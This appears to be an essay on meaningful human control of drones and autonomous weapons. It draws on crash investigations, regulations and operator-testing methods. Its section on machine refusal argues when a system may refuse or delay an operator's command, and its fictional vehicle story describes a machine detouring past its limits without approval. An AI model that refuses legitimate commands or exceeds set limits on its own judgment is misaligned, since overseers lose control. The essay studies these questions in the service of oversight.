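The NTSB attributed the Predator B crash to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. But the pilot had not completed the training on handovers and had flown mostly an older Predator, whose console had no lever to match during a handover. The consoles had also frozen 16 times in less than five months. In 2004, a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had lost its engine after the same kind of switch between consoles, but its crew restarted it. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* (Carrigan, Long and colleagues) identifies many underlying errors that the NTSB's report did not address.

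After the accident, designers proposed blocking a transfer when the levers on the two consoles disagreed. This would have prevented the crash, but a frozen console may not report its lever positions correctly. A safer design would compare the new console's lever with the aircraft's actual fuel setting, so that a frozen console couldn't block the transfer. Using separate levers for the fuel and the camera would be even simpler. A distinctive alarm for engine failure might have given the pilot time to correct the mistake, though it would not have prevented it.

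### Three Watchkeeper accidents

Watchkeeper lands automatically. Its crew can cancel a landing or override some of the software's checks, but they can't move the control surfaces directly.

In October 2014, a Watchkeeper flown by a civilian crew crashed at West Wales Airport, as reported in Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The crew had taken precautions because of the weather. According to FlightGlobal, these led the software to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the aircraft pitched into the ground. Thales, the manufacturer, later gave a presentation on the use of a command called Master Override in this accident, so the precautions appear to have included that command.

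On 2 November 2015, an army crew was trying to land another Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down in fog. Two lasers under the aircraft measured its height, but their beams reflected off the cloud below. They gave readings of less than a metre when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up, so the software started checking for a touchdown. A separate check could have cancelled the landing because of these false readings, but the crew had already overridden it, following their reference cards.

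A timer cancelled the landing because the aircraft hadn't completed a touchdown within 2.8 seconds. The crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" and sent the land command again in case the aircraft hadn't received it, but the aircraft had already left its approach mode. It turned away towards the start of the landing route, and the crew had to press abort. On the second attempt, the timer cancelled the landing again.

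For the third attempt, the crew selected Master Override, which suppresses every automatic abort, to make sure the aircraft would land. The software registered a touchdown at 325 feet, and this time nothing cancelled the landing. The aircraft continued its approach for another 57 seconds. At 23 feet, it lowered its nose, a step meant to press the front wheel onto the runway after landing. It hit the ground at an angle of 35 degrees.

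The crew apparently saw the aborts as an obstacle to landing, but the timer was protecting the aircraft from a false touchdown. They had some time to investigate. Based on the inquiry's figures for fuel load and consumption, the aircraft could have flown for about seven more hours, although the crew had planned to land by 16:00 and the weather was poor. Even with Master Override selected, they could have aborted the landing themselves if they had recognised the danger.

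The evidence largely supports the headline of The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The software could have compared the laser readings with the aircraft's other height measurements before registering a touchdown. A message such as "Touchdown detected at 362 feet, landing cancelled" would have been much more informative to the crew than "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

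The choice of overrides was also poor. The Defence Safety Authority lists 20 causes of an automatic abort, of which 12 had their own override. The timeout did not, so the crew could suppress it only by suppressing all the others too. A known fault had swapped two of the individual overrides. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the authority, later criticised the "disproportionate level of complexity" facing Watchkeeper crews, although he was discussing two other crashes in 2017.

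The opposite error occurred in June 2018, when, Forces News reported, a Watchkeeper touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth and its computer failed to register the landing. The software aborted the landing near the end of the runway, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point.

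If the pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction, cutting the engine was an understandable reaction. A prominent message such as "Landing cancelled, climbing for another attempt" might have prevented the shutdown. The software could also have asked the pilot to confirm the command, but the delay could have been dangerous if the aircraft had been out of control.

### Should a machine refuse a command?

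The Nogales accident is a good argument for protective limits. The pilot did not intend to shut off the fuel, and software could have instantly recognised that doing so in flight was probably a mistake. People on the ground also have an interest in such limits, since they can't protect themselves from an operator's slip.

Some machines already reject commands. Watchkeeper's ground computer checks whether a flight command would keep the aircraft clear of terrain, inside permitted airspace and within gliding distance of an emergency landing site, and the aircraft itself accepts only valid commands. Herrmann would also allow a system to end an intervention that might become dangerous.

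The main argument for final human authority is that software can refuse a sensible command because its information is wrong. Software that registers a landing while still 325 feet up could make this mistake. A similar problem occurred in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with a tailwind. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight, about nine seconds after the first one touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

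The restriction on reverse thrust was meant to keep the reversers from opening in flight. Two years earlier, one had done so on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. Removing a limit because it once caused an accident could therefore make a system less safe.

An operator with final authority can break a normally sensible rule, for example by landing a drone outside the approved area when it is failing above a crowd. It is also hard to hold an operator responsible for an accident if the machine blocked the command that would have prevented it.

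The balance depends on the command. Let q be the probability that a command is a mistake, H the harm from obeying a mistaken command, and R the harm from refusing a correct one. Refusing does less harm on average if

qH > (1 − q)R, or equivalently q > R / (H + R).

Suppose an operator orders a survey drone to cross the site boundary. If a mistaken crossing does harm equivalent to 1,000 minutes of lost work on average, and refusing a legitimate one loses 2 minutes, the drone should refuse whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 500. By contrast, a mistaken pause might lose 1 minute and refusing a necessary one 1,000, so the drone would have to be 99.9% certain of a mistake before refusing, and in practice it should always obey an order to pause.

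Designers don't have to choose between immediate obedience and outright refusal. The table suggests how a drone could respond to different commands.

| Command | Harm if mistaken | Harm if delayed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Usually small | Possibly large | Obey at once |
| Change the order of survey strips | Small | Small | Wait a few seconds, so that the operator can cancel |
| Shut off the engine at high altitude | Large | Usually small | State the consequence and require confirmation |
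| Cross the site boundary | Large | Usually small | Refuse until the operator deliberately disables the limit |

Confirmation prompts work best when they are rare, so that operators don't confirm by reflex. The prompt should also state the consequence, such as "This will shut off the engine at 15,000 feet", because a generic "Are you sure?" gives the operator no reason to stop.

Delayed execution gives the operator or a colleague time to notice a mistake. Like a veto window, it is suitable only when the robot is safe while it waits.

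An override that requires a deliberate action preserves human authority without making a limit easy to remove by accident. The override should disable one limit at a time, show what the software has detected, and expire after the manoeuvre the operator needs it for. At Boscombe Down, the override that the crew selected before the first approach was still active when the aircraft crashed. An override must also be quick enough for an emergency, because one that takes a minute to activate is no use when a drone will hit something in ten seconds.

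If the robot refuses a command, it should immediately report the refusal and the reason. Otherwise the operator may conclude that the link has failed and respond to the wrong problem. The pilot near Nogales made a similar mistake in concluding that a working console had frozen. The robot could also offer the closest command it would accept, such as flying to the boundary and hovering there.

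## Judging whether human control is meaningful

Human control of the survey drones is meaningful if it lets people understand, direct and answer for what the drones do. An operator who can pause the drones, steer them and overrule their limits may still lack meaningful control. Anyone who has to approve the arrangement, buy it or investigate an accident needs to know whether the control is meaningful, but there is no agreed test. The term comes from a dispute about weapons, and experts still disagree about whether control depends mainly on the operator's power to intervene, on how well engineers have designed and tested the machine, or on the orders a commander gives before it sets off.

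### From weapons to a general idea

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapon systems. By 2014 it had become a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" rules out control that exists in name only. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation.

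Governments that agreed on little else could accept the phrase "meaningful human control" because it was open to many interpretations, but the United States criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

In 2015 two American analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, tried to define "meaningful human control" more precisely. They wanted people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether an attack was lawful. They also wanted designers to test the weapon, and armed forces to train its operators, well enough for control to be effective. None of this requires that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch. For example, a soldier who fires an artillery shell can't call it back, but may know very well where it will land.

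Later definitions usually do include a power to intervene. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share:

- Operators have enough training, and clear enough information, to make good decisions about the system.
- They can change its settings, switch it off or stop a particular action, and have time to understand the situation before they do.
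- Engineers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable for it at every stage, from design to disposal.

This checklist is useful, but it doesn't establish how much time, training or testing is enough, or whether strength in one element can make up for weakness in another.

### Reasons and responsibility

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based an account of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child has this kind of control even if no child appears, but a sleepwalker doesn't, because they would carry on whatever reasons there were to stop.

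Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to machines with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. Under the tracing condition, that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

The reason for keeping the survey drones inside the boundary is that they could hurt people outside it. A drone that also keeps away from visitors who wander onto the site tracks that reason fairly well, while one that responds only to a line on a map tracks it badly, even if it obeys every command. Tracing fails if the operator has never learned how the planning software goes wrong, the manager assumes that the operator has, and the manufacturer disclaims responsibility.

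By this account, a machine could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, and having a stop button might not give a person meaningful control. This test is more demanding than checking for a stop button, but it is also harder to apply, because an assessor would need to know how the drone would behave in situations that haven't happened yet.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons should prevail when they conflict. The operator wants to finish before dark, the site's owner wants every strip surveyed, and the regulator wants nobody hurt. A drone that will not cross the boundary frustrates the operator's immediate intention but serves the regulator's purpose. The theory explains how both people can have some control over the drone.

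Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later turned the two conditions into four properties that an engineer can look for. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. The examples below apply them to the survey site.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| The designers have defined the conditions, including moral ones, in which the machine should operate, and something keeps it within them | The drones fly only over ground that the organisers have cleared of people, and an independent monitor enforces the boundary |
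| The people and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of their surroundings | The operator and the planning software both have the crane in the right place |
| People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | The operator can pause a drone in time and needs nobody's permission to do so |
| At least one person linked to the machine's actions is aware of their responsibility | The operator and the manager both know who answers for the choice of route |

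### Intervention, certification or command

Many people take control to mean the power to step in while the machine is working. The main argument for this view is that designers can't foresee everything. Someone at a survey site can see that a crane has moved and respond at once. The argument against it is that people get tired, distracted and confused. For example, the pilot shut off the fuel in the Predator B accident near Nogales.

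Mary Cummings argued in 2019 for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Since people make mistakes under time pressure, requiring a person to approve every action can make a weapon more dangerous. Cummings would have people exercise control earlier, when they decide how to use the weapon and test whether it performs well enough.

Certification works best when the robot operates in the conditions in which engineers tested it. The Mars helicopter and the Melbourne light-show drones both came down in conditions their designers had not planned for. A certificate can specify the permitted conditions, but someone or something still has to notice when the robot goes outside them. After a software update, the robot may also be running a different version from the one that was certified.

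Hepworth and colleagues propose a third approach, "meaningful human command", based on mission command, a military practice in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose, a desired outcome and limits, then lets them decide how to proceed. They argue that this suits robots in war better than constant supervision. An enemy can jam the link that an operator needs in order to intervene, and waiting for a person can take away the speed that made the robot worth using. In addition, armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

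A fictional story illustrates the idea. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, chooses one of the three routes it proposes and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2–3%. This is within its authority, so it only reports the change. Then it reaches a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%. It sends a message, detects that the message hasn't arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

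Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good initiative, and with a dying soldier on board it probably is. But the commander approved a decision the vehicle was already carrying out. The order didn't cover a lost link. A better order might have allowed a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle couldn't contact the commander. The vehicle would then have stayed within limits a person had chosen, much as a Mars rover does between commands.

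The story also can't show that such a vehicle would work, because the vehicle understood its orders only as Hepworth and colleagues wrote it to. They use the story to argue that more of the principles of mission command apply to machines than an earlier assessment found. They accept that mutual trust, one of those principles, doesn't apply to machines, although a commander can have confidence in a machine.

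The disagreement over meaningful human control is narrower than the names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues criticise it as micromanagement, but their own definition of it doesn't require steering by hand. Under most definitions, a commander who sets limits, receives reports and can call the vehicle back has meaningful control. The actual dispute is about what a robot should do when it reaches a limit and nobody answers. It should usually stop if stopping is safe, but if stopping could kill someone, a person should have decided beforehand how far past the limit it may go.

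The three approaches also apply at different times. On the survey site, engineers can certify the boundary monitor before any flight, the manager can set the purpose and limits of the day's mission, and the operator can deal with whatever the others missed. How much to rely on the operator depends on the time available and the quality of the link.

### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

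The directive requires operators to have understandable controls, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exemption from this review covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

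The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group moved away from "meaningful human control", and its draft *Rolling text* (2025) requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

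In that draft, the phrase meant that states should keep such weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. The weapons should not be able to change their missions significantly without human intervention. States should also provide understandable controls and training, and try to keep people from trusting the automation too readily.

Under one measure, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that switched itself off after an hour might satisfy the measure even if nobody could stop it sooner.

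The group's final report, adopted in September 2026, still calls for human control and judgment, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. By contrast, a month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had described realistic testing, and adequately predictable and reliable targeting, as essential to meaningful human control.

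Smaller changes in wording can also affect what states must do. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that one paragraph used to require states to ensure that people understand a weapon, and now requires only that people can understand it. A state could meet the weaker requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody read it.

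States also interpret the phrase "control and human judgment" differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting that references to it set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Austria regretted the last-minute deletions and called for negotiations on a protocol. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

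The review conference in November 2026 left "meaningful human control" as a diplomatic phrase that no one can yet enforce. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

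Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains one of the more detailed legal descriptions of human oversight for civilian systems. The provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

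The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the current consolidated text may give later dates. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves civil drones mainly to aviation law, where EU lawmakers must take the oversight requirements into account when they write new rules. Article 14 would therefore be a good guide for the survey company, but it probably would not bind the company directly.

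The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and plans a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. While preparing the code, an IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its level of autonomy. The master does not have to be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary.

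None of these provisions sets a minimum response time or success rate for the operator. A company that gives its operator a stop button, a manual and a day's training could therefore disagree in good faith with an inspector about whether that is enough.

### When approval becomes nominal

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes how the war in Ukraine could make human approval a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It doesn't fire weapons. People check the targets and decide how to use scarce ammunition. The article warns that exhausted staff may start to approve recommendations that they can't properly examine.

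It gives no figures for how many people share this work or how long they take, so it doesn't show that this has happened in Ukraine. As a rough calculation, 12,000 targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If a careful check takes 5 minutes, checking them all would take 1,000 hours a week. That would occupy 25 people for 40 hours each with no breaks, or 36 people if checking took up no more than 70% of each person's time, the same limit as for drone operators. Five people working 40 hours each could spend only one minute on each target.

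The true workload may be lower, because commanders don't need to consider every vehicle that the software finds. To judge whether human approval is meaningful, an assessor would want to know how many people check targets, how long they spend on each one and how often they reject one. A low rejection rate could mean that the checkers are careless or that the software is accurate. An exercise with planted errors, like the rehearsal for a veto window, would show whether the checkers catch mistakes.

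Human approval can also be too slow. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor finds and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules that people set beforehand. If so, it is better to admit that nobody approves individual interceptions than to provide a veto that nobody has time to use. People then control the interceptors by choosing where and when they fly and what they may attack. Those choices need close scrutiny because no one will correct them in flight.

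Jamming is another obstacle to meaningful human control. Some drones in Ukraine navigate or guide themselves through the last part of an attack because jamming may cut their link to the operator. Once the link is lost, the operator can't intervene, even with formal authority to do so.

The article recommends that armed forces specify, for each type of mission, where people take part, why, and how their involvement reduces speed or safety. A survey company could do the same for each decision its drones make.

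### From performance to control

Most experiments on supervised robots measure how well operators perform, not whether they have meaningful control. The following argument connects the two:

1. To control a robot fully, a person must be able to correct what it does as well as stop it.
2. A person can correct a robot only if they notice the problem, choose a suitable command and get it to the robot in time.
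3. Automation that adjusts its own level may help people notice problems, while taking from them the choice of who acts.
4. Good performance is therefore necessary for meaningful control but does not guarantee it, and an assessor has to examine the operator's authority separately.

A survey operator who can stop a drone but not correct its course has only part of the control they need. They can keep it from crossing the boundary but can't get it past the crane, so they may have to choose between a dangerous flight and no survey. A stop button alone is enough for a robot that can stop safely and with little loss, because the people beyond the boundary care only about the stop and every extra command is another chance to make a mistake. That argument is weaker for an aircraft, which may be in more danger after it stops, or for a robot carrying a casualty.

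Linking control to performance raises a more serious problem, because it seems to excuse bad operators. An operator who misses an alarm while reading their phone had control and failed to use it. If missing the alarm meant they lacked control, they could escape blame by being inattentive.

Investigators should judge whether human control is meaningful by how trained, attentive people perform with the same equipment, not by one operator's lapse alone. If nine out of ten of them miss a fault at a normal workload, the design doesn't give operators a real chance of catching it, and whoever chose the design is mostly responsible. If only one in ten misses it, the investigators should look more closely at the operator involved.

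The claim about self-adjusting automation rests partly on the reconnaissance experiment, in which people noticed more changes on the map when software could decide, without consulting them, whether they needed help. A supporter of adaptive automation could reply that a choice has little value if people have no time to make it. If the software frees the survey operator to spot a drone heading for the boundary, the operator gives up control over the level of automation for a chance to stop the drone from crossing, which is much more important.

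That reply is persuasive if the operator agreed to the conditions beforehand, knows when a change has happened and can reverse it. It is weaker if the operator can't refuse. Suppose two operators each catch 90% of faults, but only one can reject a change in the level of autonomy. If an accident happens because the software stopped asking for approval near a road, only the operator who can reject the change could have prevented it by keeping approval switched on. That difference matters a great deal in deciding who should answer for the accident.

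An assessor needs evidence of both the operator's authority and the results, even if authority is worth having only when it improves results. Tests can cover only the faults that somebody thought of. When something else goes wrong, an operator may still find a solution, but only with the authority to act. Test results are also needed because an operator with full authority who notices nothing offers little protection.

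### Felt control and actual control

Asking operators whether they felt in control would be a convenient way to assess human control. George and colleagues tested how such feelings relate to behaviour in a study of 24 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology.

The participants wore a virtual-reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. The car held its speed at 50 kilometres per hour, so they could only steer. In every automated run, the software failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning.

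Each participant drove four runs with each of two kinds of automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turned the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, the software stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again after the driver had relaxed for more than a second. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, whether they were working together and whether they felt responsible.

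With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist and used less force on the wheel. This fits the idea that people respond better when they stay involved, though the experiment's simple version of traded control lacked the warnings a real car might give.

The link between behaviour and feelings was much weaker. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships but confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Even that feeling was partly mistaken, because the software followed a fixed path and never adapted to any driver. A car could seem more understanding just because it resisted less.

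Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. Shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings of control, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that feeling in control made drivers complacent.

This result could also be a coincidence. Its p-value was 0.014, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear about 1.4% of the time if none existed. But with 15 relationships to test, the chance of at least one such result is about 19% if the tests are independent. The finding about opposing forces is firmer, with a p-value of 0.001.

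Drivers' comments are more informative about responsibility than the ratings are. Some drivers felt less responsible when the software forced them into a manoeuvre, or when they had taken their hands off the wheel. One felt more responsible because they didn't trust the car. Designers should worry about a system that runs so smoothly that its operator no longer feels responsible for it, though they can't sensibly use distrust to keep people alert.

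The participants were all aged 23 to 36, and the researchers had warned them that the software could miss objects and cause collisions. By the third or fourth run, they must have been expecting a failure, so their reactions were probably quicker than those of someone whose car has worked perfectly for a year. George and colleagues present the study mainly as a trial of the method, and the method is worth copying. If survey operators report excellent control but miss half of the faults, their company learns that it can't rely on their confidence.

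### Testing with unexpected faults

An assessor can start with questions about authority, which require no test flights. For each important decision, the assessor asks who can change the level of automation, whether the operator can refuse a change, who chose the limits, and who would answer for an accident. It helps to ask the operator, the manager and the manufacturer separately. If they name different people, or nobody, the tracing condition has failed.

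The main test is to introduce faults that the operator doesn't expect and see how they respond. The survey company could do this in a simulator, or by flying real drones over empty ground with a second pilot ready to take over. The operator should supervise the usual four drones, answer the usual radio calls and work a normal shift, including the last hour, when they are tired. Long stretches should pass without a fault.

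The faults should include some that the drone doesn't report, such as a mistyped waypoint or a position that has stopped updating. The team should decide beforehand what counts as success, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a near miss.

For each fault, the assessor records whether the operator noticed it, how long they took to send a command, and whether the command solved the problem before any harm would have occurred.

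| Stage | Faults that got this far | What to examine if many fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Operator noticed the fault | 92 | Display, alarms, number of drones |
| Command arrived in time | 78 | Controls, link, distance from danger |
| Command corrected the problem | 70 | Available commands, training |

The operators noticed 92% of the faults but corrected only 70%, so a test of detection alone would have made their control look much better than it was. The largest loss was the 14 faults they noticed but did not act on. Faster controls would therefore help more than another alarm.

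To interpret these numbers, the assessor should count how often operators step in when nothing is wrong, since someone who pauses every drone once a minute would catch nearly every fault but ruin the survey. Running the same faults in a simulator with no operator also helps. If the drones avoid harm on their own in 65 of the 100 cases, the operator prevented harm in only about five.

A small test can easily give false reassurance. If operators miss a fraction m of faults, and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

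m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults injected, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Operators who catch 20 out of 20 test faults could still be missing about one in seven overall. To support a claim that its operators miss no more than one fault in 100, a company needs about 300 trials without a miss. If they miss one, it needs about 470.

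Trials are independent only if one result doesn't make another more likely. Three hundred trials with one excellent operator are little evidence of how well the rest of the staff would perform. Each kind of fault also needs a separate count. If the 300 trials are split equally among ten kinds of fault, there are only 30 of each, and operators who catch all 30 faults of one kind could still be missing almost 10% of faults of that kind.

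Getting enough trials while keeping the faults unexpected is the hardest part. With one fault in every two-hour session, 300 faults take 600 hours. Twenty operators could each do 15 sessions, but after a few they would know a fault was coming. Adding sessions with no fault preserves some of the surprise but takes even longer. An assessor should report results for each operator's first fault separately from those for later faults, because the first is the closest to a real surprise.

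Few companies will run 300 trials for every serious fault, so most can't show that their operators are extremely reliable and should avoid designs that depend on it. Suppose 20 perfect trials support an operator miss rate of no more than 14%, and engineers have shown that the independent boundary monitor fails no more than once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same drone no more than about once in 7,000 times. That calculation wouldn't hold if they shared a position sensor, so some of the injected faults should affect the sensors.

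The results apply to the software, staffing and number of drones in the test. If the company adds a fifth drone or installs an update that changes how the drones request help, it should repeat at least the trials that the change could affect.
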